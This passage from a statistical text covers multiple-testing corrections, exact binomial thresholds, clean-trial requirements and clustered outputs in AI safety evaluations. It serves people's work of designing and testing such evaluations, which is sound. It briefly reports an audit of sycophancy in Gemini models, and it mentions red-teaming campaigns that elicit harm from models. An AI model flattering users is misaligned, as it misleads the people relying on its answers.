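| Maximum, raw | 9.4% | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Maximum, studentised | 9.4% | 4.9 | 10.1 |
| Balanced, raw | 13.4% | 5.2 | 10.6 |
| Balanced, studentised | 9.7% | 4.9 | 10.1 |

The raw maximum missed most of the real effects. Dividing each statistic by its standard error solved the problem, and balancing the studentised statistics added nothing. Balancing is therefore most useful for statistics whose standard error has no simple formula.

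Balancing the raw statistics produced too many false rejections because the plain bootstrap treats each variable's estimated standard deviation as the true one. A calculation using Student's t distribution, which allows for error in that estimate, gives a false rejection rate of about 13% here. For one-sided tests of 60 behaviours on 40 trials, the same calculation gives about 10% instead of the nominal 5%, even when the scores are normal. Positive skewness lowers the rate. The raw maximum is less affected because its threshold depends on the scores of all the variables, whereas a balanced threshold depends mainly on the scores of its own variable. At 400 observations, the error rate under balancing fell from 13.4% to 10.7%.

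Romano and Wolf prove their results only for a fixed number of hypotheses, as in classical theory.

Equal shares may also be unsuitable when some failures are much more serious than others. The evaluator can instead give each behaviour a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and flag a behaviour if its p-value is at most its weight times α. If 5 severe behaviours out of 60 receive half of a 5% allowance, each severe behaviour has a level of 0.5% and each of the others has 0.045%. A behaviour 3 standard errors above tolerance then passes 34% of the time if it is severe and 62% if it is not, compared with 55% under equal shares. Like the Bonferroni correction, this rule does not take advantage of correlations between behaviours.

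### Removing flagged behaviours and testing the rest

A threshold for 60 behaviours is stricter than necessary once the evaluator has flagged some of them. The Romano–Wolf step-down procedure takes advantage of this:

1. Compute the threshold for the largest of all d statistics and flag every behaviour above it.
2. Remove the flagged behaviours and recompute the threshold for the largest of the remaining statistics, using the same resamples.
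3. Flag any remaining behaviour above the new threshold, and repeat until a round produces no new flags.

The probability of flagging any behaviour that is within tolerance is at most α across all rounds of testing. Before the first round with such a false alarm, the evaluator has removed only behaviours that exceeded their tolerances, so all the behaviours within tolerance are still in the set. The threshold for this set is at least as high as the threshold for the behaviours within tolerance alone, because adding behaviours cannot lower the maximum. A false alarm therefore requires the largest statistic among the behaviours within tolerance to exceed the threshold for those behaviours alone, which happens with probability at most α.

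The table shows how the threshold falls for independent, normally distributed statistics, starting from 60 behaviours. The last column is again for a behaviour 3 standard errors above tolerance.

| Behaviours still in the test | Threshold, in standard errors | False pass |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3.14 | 55% |
| 50 | 3.08 | 53% |
| 40 | 3.02 | 51% |
| 20 | 2.80 | 42% |
| 10 | 2.57 | 33% |

The gain is small unless the model fails on a large share of the behaviours. It can be much larger when some statistics are noisier than others and the evaluator uses their raw maximum. In the two-behaviour example, flagging the noisy behaviour lowers the threshold for the steady one from 0.52 to 0.13 points. But if the noisy behaviour is within tolerance, it will usually stay in the test and keep the threshold high.

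The balanced version removes this dependence. It keeps each behaviour's own bootstrap distribution throughout and, in each round, recomputes only the common level γ from the remaining behaviours. Romano and Wolf prove that, in large samples, this controls the family-wise error rate and gives every behaviour within tolerance the same chance of a false alarm.

### Accepting some false alarms

Controlling the family-wise error rate makes sense if a single flag would delay a release. If a flag only sends transcripts to a human reviewer, a looser limit may be enough.

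The evaluator can use a threshold based on the k-th largest statistic, which limits the chance of k or more false alarms. In Romano and Wolf's simulations with 20 real effects and no correlation, the studentised method found 14.3 of them with k = 3 and 10.1 with k = 1. Step-down testing becomes more complicated because up to k − 1 of the behaviours already flagged may be false alarms. The evaluator has to add each possible group of k − 1 flagged behaviours back to the unflagged ones, compute a threshold for each resulting set, and use the highest. With 20 flags and k = 3, there are 190 such groups. Romano and Wolf suggest considering only the least significant flags, to keep the number of groups to at most 50.

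The false discovery rate is the expected share of false alarms among all flags, counted as zero if there are no flags. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is the most common way to control it. The evaluator sorts the p-values, finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest is at most i × q/d, where q is the permitted rate and d is the number of behaviours, and flags the i behaviours with the smallest p-values. With 60 behaviours and q = 10%, a behaviour flagged on its own needs a p-value of at most 0.0017, but three behaviours with p-values of 0.005 would all be flagged. The standard guarantee covers independent tests and some forms of positive dependence.

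This rate is an average over repeated evaluations, so it doesn't limit the share of false alarms in any one of them. A procedure with a 10% rate could raise no false alarms in nine evaluations out of ten and only false alarms in the tenth. Romano and Wolf complain that researchers often control the average and then interpret their results as if they had controlled the actual share.

They offer a procedure that limits the probability that the actual share exceeds a chosen value, such as 20%. The evaluator starts with the ordinary step-down test and stops if it flags fewer than 4 behaviours. Otherwise, the evaluator repeats the test with k = 2 and stops if it flags fewer than 9, then with k = 3 and a cutoff of 14, and so on. The flags from the last test are final. In the simulations with 20 real effects, this procedure found 14.8 of them.

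### Which corrections work with fewer than 100 items

Arawjo compared eleven ways of handling multiple tests in small AI evaluations, including no correction at all. Arawjo simulated 3, 5, 10 or 20 models or prompts answering the same items and tested every pair for a difference. With 20 models there are 190 pairs, and their test statistics are strongly correlated because the pairs share both items and models. Arawjo also compared the methods on small samples drawn from real benchmark results for groups of three or five models.

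The table gives the family-wise error rate at a nominal 5%. Shaffer's procedure refines Holm's method by using logical links between comparisons. For example, if models A and B differ, model C can't be equal to both.

| Items | Romano–Wolf, simulated continuous scores | Shaffer, simulated continuous scores | Romano–Wolf, real pass/fail scores | Shaffer, real pass/fail scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
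| 10 | – | – | 7.8% | 0.4% |
| 15 | 1.2% | 1.4% | 4.6% | 0.7% |
| 30 | 2.9% | 2.3% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| 50 | 4.1% | 3.2% | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| 100 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 4.3% | 3.7% |

Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf for 30 or more items and Shaffer's procedure for fewer, but the difference in power between them was negligible. Power here is how often a method found the best model to be significantly different from every other model. On continuous scores, averaged over all the simulated sample sizes, it was 41.5% for Romano–Wolf, 41.6% for Shaffer and 39.3% for Bonferroni. On the real data, it was 14.3% for Romano–Wolf and 15.1% for Shaffer. Benjamini–Hochberg had the highest power in every comparison, but it controls a different error rate.

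Resampling did worse when the goal was a set of confidence intervals that all contain their true differences. With 15 pass/fail items, intervals from a studentised bootstrap of the maximum achieved this in only 78% of simulations, against a target of 95%. Intervals with a Šidák correction, which is slightly less strict than Bonferroni, achieved it in 99.5%. Arawjo therefore recommends Šidák for intervals at these sample sizes.

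These results apply only partly to tests of behaviours against a tolerance. When two models are equally good, the differences between their scores tend to be roughly symmetric, so skewness distorts the comparison less than it distorts a one-sided test of a failure rate. Shaffer's procedure also relies on logical links between hypotheses, which are absent here because one behaviour exceeding its tolerance implies nothing about another. Without those links, the procedure reduces to Holm's method, which would be the natural equivalent for an evaluator with fewer than 30 trials.

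Arawjo also makes an exception when any model in the comparison has fewer than five passes or fewer than five failures. Shaffer's procedure should then replace Romano–Wolf for all the comparisons, because Romano–Wolf can raise too many false alarms. This matters for safety evaluations because a behaviour with a true failure rate of 5% has fewer than five failures in 40 trials about 95% of the time.

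### Simultaneous thresholds in AI evaluation

Rink and Brannath (2022), in *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance*, use a transformation very close to Beran's, although they don't cite Beran. They consider a researcher who tests several classifiers on one small dataset, picks the best, and wants a lower confidence bound for its true accuracy. That classifier's observed accuracy is likely to be too high, because luck helps decide which classifier scores highest.

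Rink and Brannath resample the test items and pass each classifier's resampled accuracies through its own bootstrap distribution. They take the largest transformed value in each resample to get the distribution of the maximum. To find the lower bound, they reweight the winning classifier's results to reduce its weighted accuracy, and stop where the observed accuracy would be just statistically significant after allowing for the choice among classifiers. Lee and Young's weighted version of prepivoting changes each observation's chance of being resampled for a similar reason, but Rink and Brannath use only one layer of resampling.

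They tested the method with 50 to 150 evaluation items and 5,000 simulated datasets per setting. Its bounds reached the target coverage more reliably than the alternatives and were somewhat conservative in the simpler settings. In an example with 175 tumour samples, the chosen classifier had an observed accuracy of 96.0%. The method gave a lower bound of 92.8%, compared with 91.0% for an exact binomial bound with a Šidák correction. The classifiers were versions of the same model with different settings, so they probably made many of the same mistakes. Unlike the Šidák correction, resampling can account for this overlap.

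An evaluator could adapt this by replacing classifiers with behaviours and accuracy with the failure rate. The evaluator would flag a behaviour when the lower bound for its failure rate exceeded its tolerance. The method can't produce a bound from identical results, since reweighting them changes nothing, but the evaluator wouldn't need one for a behaviour with no failures.

Zhang, Belloni and colleagues (2025), in *Fisher Random Walk*, apply a simultaneous bootstrap to human preferences between pairs of answers from language models. They estimate how far one model's preference score exceeds another's on average within a domain, such as medical questions, even if nobody has compared the two models directly. Checking whether one model is the best in several domains means testing many combinations of model pair and domain, so they control the family-wise error rate across these tests with a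 wild bootstrap that uses normal weights.

In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) look for patterns in a model's errors. In one audit, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 160 questions about linked tables, and they tested whether each of ten yes/no properties of the questions was associated with errors. They used half the questions to select patterns and the other half to confirm them. One of their selection rules shuffles the errors across questions, records the largest difference in error rates over the ten properties, and repeats this 499,999 times to set a single threshold for all ten.

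At a 5% level, this rule selected three patterns. Testing each property separately at 5% selected four, and Benjamini–Hochberg selected two at q = 5% and six at q = 10%. The correction at q = 10% could select more patterns than uncorrected testing at 5% because, with ten tests, the sixth-smallest p-value only has to be below 0.06. All the selected patterns passed the check on the other half of the questions.

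The common threshold in this audit was unbalanced because it applied to raw differences between groups of different sizes. The reported error rates imply that one property held for 80 of the 160 questions and another for 20. The standard error of the difference is about 1.5 times as large for the second property. A threshold at 2.8 standard errors for the first property is therefore at 1.9 for the second, which makes a false alarm roughly 12 times as likely. Beran's transformation would give the two properties equal shares of the error.

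Repantis and colleagues also propose a method that compares the real properties with randomly shuffled "decoys" and aims for an estimated false discovery share of at most 10%. On a benchmark with 41 properties and no real associations, it falsely selected at least one pattern in about 23% of simulations with 100 decoys and 9.8% with 1,000. Checking the selections on separate questions reduced these rates to 8.4% and 3.7%. The method had low power because both halves of the data were small. With 80 questions in each half, it confirmed a real pattern in 80% of simulations only when the pattern changed the error rate by at least about 36 percentage points.

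## Pass/fail scores and rare failures

Many safety evaluations record only whether the model failed, but the second-order theorems about prepivoting assume continuous scores. A failure count is always a whole number, so a threshold on it cannot achieve most false-alarm rates. A rare behaviour also often produces no failures, in which case every bootstrap resample contains no failures either.

### A count moves in steps

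With 40 trials of a behaviour whose true failure rate is exactly 5%, the evaluator can choose only among the false-alarm rates in this table. The last column is for 60 independent behaviours of the same kind.

| Flag at | False-alarm rate, one behaviour | Family-wise error rate, 60 behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 failures | 13.8% | almost 100% |
| 5 failures | 4.8% | 95% |
| 6 failures | 1.4% | 57% |
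| 7 failures | 0.34% | 18% |
| 8 failures | 0.07% | 4.2% |
| 9 failures | 0.01% | 0.8% |

A calibration method can only move the threshold from one whole number to another, so it can't produce a rate between two rows. An evaluator with 60 behaviours can get a little closer to 5% by varying the threshold across behaviours. For example, flagging two severe behaviours at 7 failures and the other 58 at 8 gives a family-wise rate of 4.7%. The evaluator has to pick the two before seeing the data.

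The Edgeworth expansion for a count has an extra term to describe these steps. In the notation of the skewness correction, the expansion in *Normal approximation and smoothness for sums of means of lattice-valued random variables* (2013) is

P(S ≤ x) ≈ Φ(x) − γ(x² − 1)φ(x)/6 + eψφ(x)/(σ√n)

Here e is the gap between neighbouring scores, which is 1 for pass/fail data, and σ is the standard deviation of one score. The factor ψ is a sawtooth that runs between −1/2 and 1/2 as x moves from one possible count to the next. For 40 trials at a 5% failure rate, the skewness term adds 1.9 percentage points to the false-alarm rate of a nominal 5% test, and the sawtooth term can add or subtract up to 3.7 points. Both terms shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so the sawtooth term can still be the larger of the two however many trials the evaluator runs.

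Adding one trial can more than halve the false-alarm rate. With 49 trials and a 5% tolerance, the normal threshold is 4.96 failures, so the evaluator flags at 5 and has a false-alarm rate of 9.7%. With 50 trials, the threshold is 5.03, so the evaluator flags at 6 and the rate drops to 3.8%. Correcting the threshold for skewness only moves the drop to a different number of trials. The corrected test has a false-alarm rate of 7.9% with 46 trials and 2.9% with 47.

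Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002), in *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*, used expansions to compare the standard normal interval for a failure rate with four alternatives. They describe the standard interval's coverage as "persistently poor" and contrary to nearly all conventional wisdom. For example, the uncorrected normal test gets worse when the number of trials rises from 46 to 49, which contradicts the conventional view that more data always helps.

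The exact binomial test's false-alarm rate also changes in jumps, but it never exceeds the test's level. With 40 trials, the test flags a behaviour at 5 failures. With 41 trials, flagging at 5 would give a false-alarm rate of 5.3%, so the threshold rises to 6 and the rate falls to 1.6%. For a behaviour that fails 20% of the time, the extra trial raises the chance of a false pass from 8% to 14%. An evaluator who can choose the number of trials should therefore check a few nearby values first.

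Whole-number grades also move in steps, but the steps are usually small compared with the spread of the scores. With 40 trials, the sawtooth term is at most 0.4 percentage points if the grades have a standard deviation of 2 points. It can reach 2.7 percentage points if a judge model gives nearly every transcript the lowest grade and the standard deviation is only 0.3 points.

### What is unproved and what fails

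Koike's theorems exclude pass/fail scores because these have no Stein kernel. A distribution can have one only if its support, the set of values it covers, is convex, meaning that it has no gaps, but pass/fail scores take only the values 0 and 1. Suppose the smooth function g is flat near 0 and near 1, and rises from 0 to 1 in between. For a 5% failure rate, the average of (X − μ)g(X) is 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. A Stein kernel τ would have to make the average of τ(X)g′(X) equal to this, but that average is zero for any τ because the slope of g is zero at both possible scores.

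The proof therefore doesn't apply to pass/fail scores, but the method may still work, because having a Stein kernel is sufficient but not necessary. Mammen's two-valued weights lack a kernel for the same reason, yet in Koike's simulations they performed almost exactly like the continuous beta weights that the theorems cover. The older first-order theorems, which guarantee only that the error vanishes as trials accumulate, cover bounded scores, including pass/fail scores whose failure rates stay away from zero.

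For a single pass/fail behaviour, however, second-order accuracy is impossible. The available false-alarm rates are spaced at intervals of order 1/√n, so for most sample sizes even the closest one misses the target by an amount of that order. The same is true of 60 independent behaviours with equal failure rates and a common threshold, as the jump from 18% to 4.2% shows. When the tolerances differ, the steps for different behaviours fall in different places, so the family-wise rate can change in smaller steps. Nobody seems to have proved whether the double bootstrap regains its accuracy in that case.

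An evaluator could satisfy Koike's condition by adding random noise to every score, but uniform noise wide enough to fill the gap between 0 and 1 nearly triples the variance of a score with a 5% failure rate. Randomising only the decision avoids this extra variance. With 40 trials, flagging every behaviour with 5 or more failures, and 2.2% of those with exactly 4, gives a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%. However, few developers would accept a flag that depended on a random draw.

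Binomial probabilities also give the effect of prepivoting on a pass/fail test with 40 trials. The table shows the results for a 5% tolerance and a nominal 5% level, assuming infinitely many resamples.

| Method | P-value for 5 failures | Flags at | False-alarm rate | False pass at a true rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial | 0.048 | 5 failures | 4.8% | 8% |
| Plain bootstrap | 0.119 | 7 failures | 0.3% | 29% |
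| Studentised bootstrap | 0.055 | 6 failures | 1.4% | 16% |
| Double bootstrap, plain statistic | 0.055 | 6 failures | 1.4% | 16% |
| Double bootstrap, studentised statistic | 0.055 | 6 failures | 1.4% | 16% |

The second layer lowers the threshold from 7 failures to 6, which corrects half of the plain bootstrap's error. Dividing by the standard error has the same effect, and doing both lowers the threshold no further. All three improved versions fall just short of flagging 5 failures, which the exact test flags without resampling.

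### Behaviours without a single failure

A behaviour with a true failure rate of 5% has a 12.9% chance (0.95⁴⁰) of producing no failures in 40 trials. If 60 behaviours all have this rate, about 8 of them will have scores that are all zero. Resampling those scores gives only zeros. The wild bootstrap also gives only zeros, because it multiplies the centred scores, which are all zero, by random weights.

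The second layer is meant to measure the first layer's error, but it resamples the same zeros, so both layers give an estimated failure rate of zero with no uncertainty.

When a behaviour shows no failures in 40 trials, the upper end of its plain bootstrap interval is 0%. This does no harm if the evaluator is only deciding whether to flag the behaviour, because nobody would flag a behaviour with no failures. It is a serious problem if the evaluator wants to clear the behaviour, because they would conclude that the model never fails. The correct 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 7.2%.

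Columns with one failure are partly affected. A resample of 40 trials misses the single failure 36% of the time, so its standard error is zero and the t statistic requires division by zero. In the double bootstrap, every second-level sample drawn from such a resample is also all zeros. The result can depend on how the software handles division by zero. At a true failure rate of 5%, about 40% of behaviours have at most one failure in 40 trials, so this problem is common.

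Resampling under the null hypothesis avoids the collapse. The evaluator simulates columns of 40 trials in which each trial fails with a probability equal to the tolerance, rather than drawing from the observed scores. With a 5% tolerance, 12.9% of the simulated columns have no failures. If the observed column also has none, the p-value for clearing the behaviour is 0.129, which is too high for the evaluator to clear it.

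But this simulation is just a slow way of computing the exact binomial test. Prepivoting leaves the p-value unchanged, because for any possible p-value q, a simulated p-value is at most q with probability exactly q.

Simulating each behaviour separately loses the correlations between behaviours, and preserving these is the main reason to resample whole transcripts. An evaluator could restore them by simulating correlated normal variables, which Koike used to generate test data. Each variable would count as a failure when it exceeded its 95th percentile. But the correlations are hard to estimate. Two independent behaviours that each fail 5% of the time fail together in an average of only 0.1 of 40 transcripts, so a single joint failure could change the estimate greatly. Applying the Bonferroni correction to exact p-values is valid for any correlations, so it doesn't require estimating them.

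### Coverage in simulated and real evaluations

The 92.5% coverage that Bowyer and colleagues found for the normal interval with 100 independent questions is an average over many true accuracies. They drew 100 accuracies at random between 0 and 1, generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes for every accuracy, and repeated the experiment five times. Both the normal and the bootstrap intervals were wider than necessary for the coverage they achieved.

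Averaging over all accuracies makes the normal interval look better than it is for rare failures, because only about one in twenty of the true values was below 5%. With 100 trials, the interval's exact coverage is 88% at a true failure rate of 5% and 63% at a rate of 1%. At 5%, nearly all the intervals that miss the true rate lie entirely below it. These misses make a model look safer than it is, which leads to false passes if the evaluator uses the interval to clear behaviours.

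Arawjo focused more on extreme pass rates, using twelve true rates from 2% to 98% and 2,000 simulated datasets per setting. The table shows the average coverage of nominal 95% intervals for pass/fail scores.

| Interval | 15 trials | 30 trials | 50 trials | 80 trials | 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.1% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| Plain bootstrap | 69.4% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 90.4% | 91.4% |
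| Studentised bootstrap | 59.8% | 74.0% | 77.2% | 84.1% | 87.5% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 96.0% | 94.6% |

The studentised bootstrap has the smallest order of error of the three large-sample methods, but it performed worst at every sample size. The likely reason is that its standard error is zero when every trial has the same result, which happens 74% of the time with 15 trials and a true pass rate of 2% or 98%. In the worst setting, the plain and studentised bootstrap intervals had a coverage of 17%.

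Arawjo also drew small samples from real benchmark results. With 15 items, the plain bootstrap covered the true value 85.5% of the time and the studentised version 73.2%. With 100 items, both were slightly above 95%. The bootstrap's problem therefore seems to be more with scores that are nearly all the same, as in a safety evaluation of a well-trained model, than with pass/fail scores as such.

Neither study included a double bootstrap. Koike and Feng tested one, but only on continuous scores. The effect of prepivoting on pass/fail evaluation data has therefore not been measured, though an evaluator can calculate it exactly for a single behaviour.

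Goyal and Ray (2026) checked their bootstrap at a strict significance level in *Mind the Cap*, a study of how limits on output length affect a language model's accuracy on maths problems in German, Thai and Swahili. They planned six tests with Holm's correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, or about 0.0083. Their studentised bootstrap resampled 250 problems, with eight answers to each. At this level it rejected true null hypotheses slightly too often, so they multiplied every p-value by 1.3.

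This calibration follows the same logic as prepivoting but uses one fixed factor instead of a second layer of resampling. The corrected test still had an error rate of 0.0092, though the difference from 0.0083 is within the simulation error of 0.0012. Goyal and Ray describe the factor as a safeguard and don't claim to have verified the calibration. The factor made no difference to their second family of six tests, in which the largest p-value was 0.0003. But a Bonferroni correction for 60 behaviours needs a level ten times stricter than theirs, and an evaluator with 40 trials has far less data, so the evaluator can't assume that a factor of 1.3 would also work there.

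### Exact tests and intervals

The Clopper–Pearson interval contains the failure rates that the exact binomial test would not reject. With 4 failures in 40 trials, the one-sided 95% lower bound is 3.5%, which is below a 5% tolerance, so the evaluator doesn't flag the behaviour. With 5 failures, the bound is 5.1%, so the evaluator flags it.

In Arawjo's simulations, the Clopper–Pearson interval's coverage was at least 95% in every setting, while the Wilson interval's fell to 90.8% in its worst. But the Clopper–Pearson interval was about 10% wider on average, so an evaluator would need roughly a fifth more trials to match Wilson's width. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) derives formulas for the extra width and the extra trials, which let an evaluator work out the necessary number of trials in advance. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval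 because they consider the Clopper–Pearson interval too wide in practice.

That preference makes sense for reporting a failure rate but less sense for setting thresholds. Wilson's lower bound exceeds the tolerance exactly when a normal test flags the behaviour, provided the test calculates its standard deviation at the tolerance. At the Bonferroni level for 60 behaviours, it therefore flags at 7 failures and has a family-wise error rate of 18%. Errors can also be one-sided without a correction. For 40 trials and a true rate of 5%, the two-sided 95% Wilson interval has a coverage of 95.2%, but every interval that misses the true rate lies above it. An evaluator who flags on the lower bound therefore raises false alarms 4.8% of the time instead of the nominal 2.5%.

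Very low tolerances make this worse. If the tolerance for a severe behaviour is 0.4%, one failure in 40 trials puts the whole 95% Wilson interval above it. A behaviour exactly at the tolerance fails at least once in 40 trials 15% of the time. The exact one-sided test at the 5% level requires at least two failures, which lowers the false-alarm rate to 1.1%.

### How many clean trials it takes

If a behaviour shows no failures in n trials, the exact 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. This is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. For 40 trials it gives 7.5%, compared with the exact 7.2%. A Bonferroni correction for 60 behaviours changes the 3 to 7.1, and the exact bound for each behaviour after 40 trials without a failure is then 16%.

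At a 5% tolerance, every method needs at least 59 clean trials for one behaviour, or 139 per behaviour for 60 behaviours. A clean record is the best possible result, so any rule that can clear a behaviour must clear it on a clean record. The rule will therefore wrongly pass a model whose failure rate is just above the tolerance at least as often as that model produces a clean record. The table also gives the minimums for stricter tolerances.

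| Tolerance | One behaviour, 5% chance of a false pass | Each of 60 behaviours, Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 139 |
| 1% | 299 | 706 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 7,087 |

These minimums protect against false passes but give a good model a poor chance of passing. A behaviour with a true failure rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 trials without a failure. Allowing one failure in 93 trials raises that chance to 76%, and allowing two in 124 raises it to 87%, with the same 5% limit on false passes at a 5% tolerance. If 60 behaviours each have a true failure rate of 1% and get 139 trials, the evaluator should expect only about 15 to pass with no failures.

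Pooling the trials supports only a weaker claim. Forty clean trials of each of 60 behaviours make 2,400 clean trials, so if the trials are independent, the average failure rate across the behaviours is below about 0.125%. But the average would also be 0.125% if one behaviour had a failure rate of 7.5% and all the others had a rate of zero.

### How much a clean record should change an evaluator's mind

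Kaur's formula for how far a clean record shifts the odds towards acceptable risk also gives a limit on what testing can show. An evaluation's "evidential ceiling" is the largest shift that a single result could produce within its budget. A clean record produces the largest shift towards safety, and rescoring or aggregating the same results can't increase it.

When the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one, the number of clean trials needed grows roughly in inverse proportion to the rate:

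| Shift in the odds towards safety | Unacceptable rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| 10 times | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| 100 times | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Kaur ties the required shift to how much worse one error is than the other. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs evidence that shifts those odds by a factor of 100. Kaur applied these limits to eight public test suites with 250 to 2,100 prompts. At a harm rate of 1%, seven of the eight are large enough to keep the chance of false certification below 5%. At a rate of 0.1%, none of them is large enough, and a model would have a 59% chance of producing no harmful output on AdvBench's 520 prompts.

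With 40 trials and an unacceptable rate twice the acceptable one, a clean record shifts the odds tenfold only if the unacceptable rate is about 11% or more. If the two rates are 5% and 2.5%, even one failure in 40 trials is evidence for the lower rate, because a 5% rate would produce two failures on average. Kaur shows that a clean record is stronger evidence than a single failure when the unacceptable rate is above a certain level, and weaker when it is below. In this case, that level is about 1.7%.

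These figures depend heavily on which acceptable rate the evaluator chooses. The 299 clean prompts that meet the 5% false-certification standard at a failure rate of 1% multiply the odds by 20 if the alternative is a model that never fails, but by only 4.5 if the alternative fails 0.5% of the time. Kaur sets the two failure rates a factor of two apart because safety reports often claim a 50% reduction. That choice is reasonable for comparing model versions, but it makes certification look harder than it would if the alternative were an almost perfectly safe model.

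The limits assume a fixed way of looking for failures, and Kaur argues that improving the search is more efficient than adding prompts. If an expert red-teaming campaign would elicit harm from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one unsuccessful campaign multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 9. Getting the same shift from ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 without a harmful response, if unsafe models respond harmfully to 0.1% of prompts and safe ones to 0.05%. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of safe models, the factor is only 1.5. An evaluator therefore needs to know the campaign's success rates against both unsafe and safe models, and can estimate the rate for unsafe models by running the campaign on a model known to have the dangerous capability.

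The whole campaign then counts as one trial, so n is 1 for this calculation, even if an expert sends a hundred prompts and adapts each one to the model's last reply.

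## Correlated model outputs and the failure of independent resampling

Counting a whole red-teaming campaign as one trial is the extreme case of a common problem. Evaluators often sample several answers to one prompt, write many prompts from one template, or score every turn of a long conversation. Trials that share a source tend to fail together, but the usual binomial, bootstrap and prepivoted thresholds assume they are independent. In the 60-behaviour example, even a modest correlation between trials distorts the thresholds more than skewness does.

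Scores can depend on each other in several ways. For example, scores for different behaviours on the same transcript are often correlated, and resampling whole transcripts preserves this correlation.

Trials that share a prompt, template, conversation or run can also be correlated. Resampling trials one at a time breaks up these groups, so the resamples vary less than the results would if the evaluator repeated the evaluation with new prompts.

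Finally, an error can be common to every trial, such as a judge model's bias, which no form of resampling can detect.

### The design effect

A cluster is a group of trials that share a source, and the intra-cluster correlation, ρ, is the correlation between two trials in the same cluster. With m trials per cluster, each trial is correlated with m − 1 others, and the variance of the average score is

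(σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where σ² is the variance of one score. The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent trials that would give an equally precise average. The effective sample size can't exceed the number of clusters divided by ρ, however many trials each cluster contains.

*KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes a medical triage evaluation set with 17,942 rows generated from nine sentences. Even a correlation of 0.2 between rows from the same sentence would make the full set worth at most 45 independent rows. Bayizere's software counts distinct sentences instead of rows, and it withheld the result.

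Suppose the evaluator in the 60-behaviour example gets the 40 trials for each behaviour by sampling five answers to each of eight prompts, with ρ = 0.2. The design effect is 1.8, so the 40 trials give about as much information as 22 independent trials. To calculate exact probabilities, we also need a model of how failure rates differ between prompts. The beta-binomial model draws each prompt's failure rate from a beta distribution, here with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 9.7 percentage points. About 84% of prompts produce no failures in five answers, while a few fail most of the time.

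The table shows what happens if the evaluator keeps the exact Bonferroni threshold for independent trials, which is 8 failures. Each behaviour has its own prompts and a true failure rate equal to the 5% tolerance.

| Prompts × answers | Design effect | False alarm, per behaviour | Family-wise error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 × 1 | 1.0 | 0.07% | 4.2% |
| 20 × 2 | 1.2 | 0.22% | 12% |
| 8 × 5 | 1.8 | 1.1% | 49% |
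| 4 × 10 | 2.8 | 3.3% | 87% |

Much weaker correlation also matters. With eight prompts and ρ = 0.05, the family-wise error rate is about 13%.

Multiplying the standard error by the square root of the design effect isn't enough to correct the threshold here. It puts the normal Bonferroni threshold at 7.8 failures, so the evaluator still flags at 8. Clustering also raises the skewness of the failure count from 0.65 to 1.14, because failures come in groups. The Cornish–Fisher correction for this skewness moves the threshold to 10.9 failures, so the evaluator should flag at 11, which matches the exact beta-binomial calculation. The family-wise error rate is then 4.7%. But a behaviour with a true failure rate of 20% falsely passes 78% of the time, compared with 44% when the evaluator uses 40 separate prompts.

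Correlation also makes a clean record weaker evidence. A behaviour with a 5% failure rate has a 24% chance of producing no failures in the eight-prompt design, compared with 13% if the trials were independent. Clearing one behaviour at the 5% level takes 85 clean trials (17 prompts with five answers each) instead of 59. Kaur warns that putting the effective sample size into a binomial formula is only a rough approximation. Here it would give a 32% chance of a clean record instead of 24%.

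### Why a second independent layer can't help

Prepivoting tests the bootstrap on artificial samples whose true average is known. If the evaluator draws individual trials, the trials in those samples are independent even when the original trials were correlated. The second layer of resampling therefore measures how well the threshold works for independent trials and does not detect error from clustering.

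The size of the uncorrected error is easy to calculate when there are many prompts. Let D be the design effect and z the normal threshold for the chosen level. The bootstrap standard error is too small by a factor of √D, so the true false-alarm rate is

1 − Φ(z/√D)

For D = 1.8 and a nominal level of 5%, the true error rate is 11%. The second bootstrap layer estimates it as 5%, so it leaves the level unchanged. Adding resamples, layers or even prompts makes no difference as long as each prompt still has five answers.

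Cavaliere and colleagues' method for biased estimators could correct a permanent error because the resamples reproduced the discrepancy between the bootstrap and the real data. Here, independent resampling removes that discrepancy at the first layer, so the second layer cannot measure it. The second layer can still correct for skewness in individual scores, and this correction may give the evaluator false confidence in the result.

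### How strongly model outputs are correlated

Some recent evaluations have measured these correlations. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) audited sycophancy in eight variants of Google's Gemini models, using 350 prompts and three kinds of system instruction to collect 8,830 responses, about 25 per prompt. Responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.171. The design effect was 5.15, so the responses were equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones and the published confidence intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow. Keough disclosed this and repeated the main comparison between model generations at the level of prompts, where the difference remained clear.

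That correlation is between responses from different models under different instructions. Repeated answers from one model to one prompt are probably more alike. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. Among the 14 models with consistent settings, the correlation between runs on the same problem ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.744. On average, about 80% of problems had the same result in all five runs.

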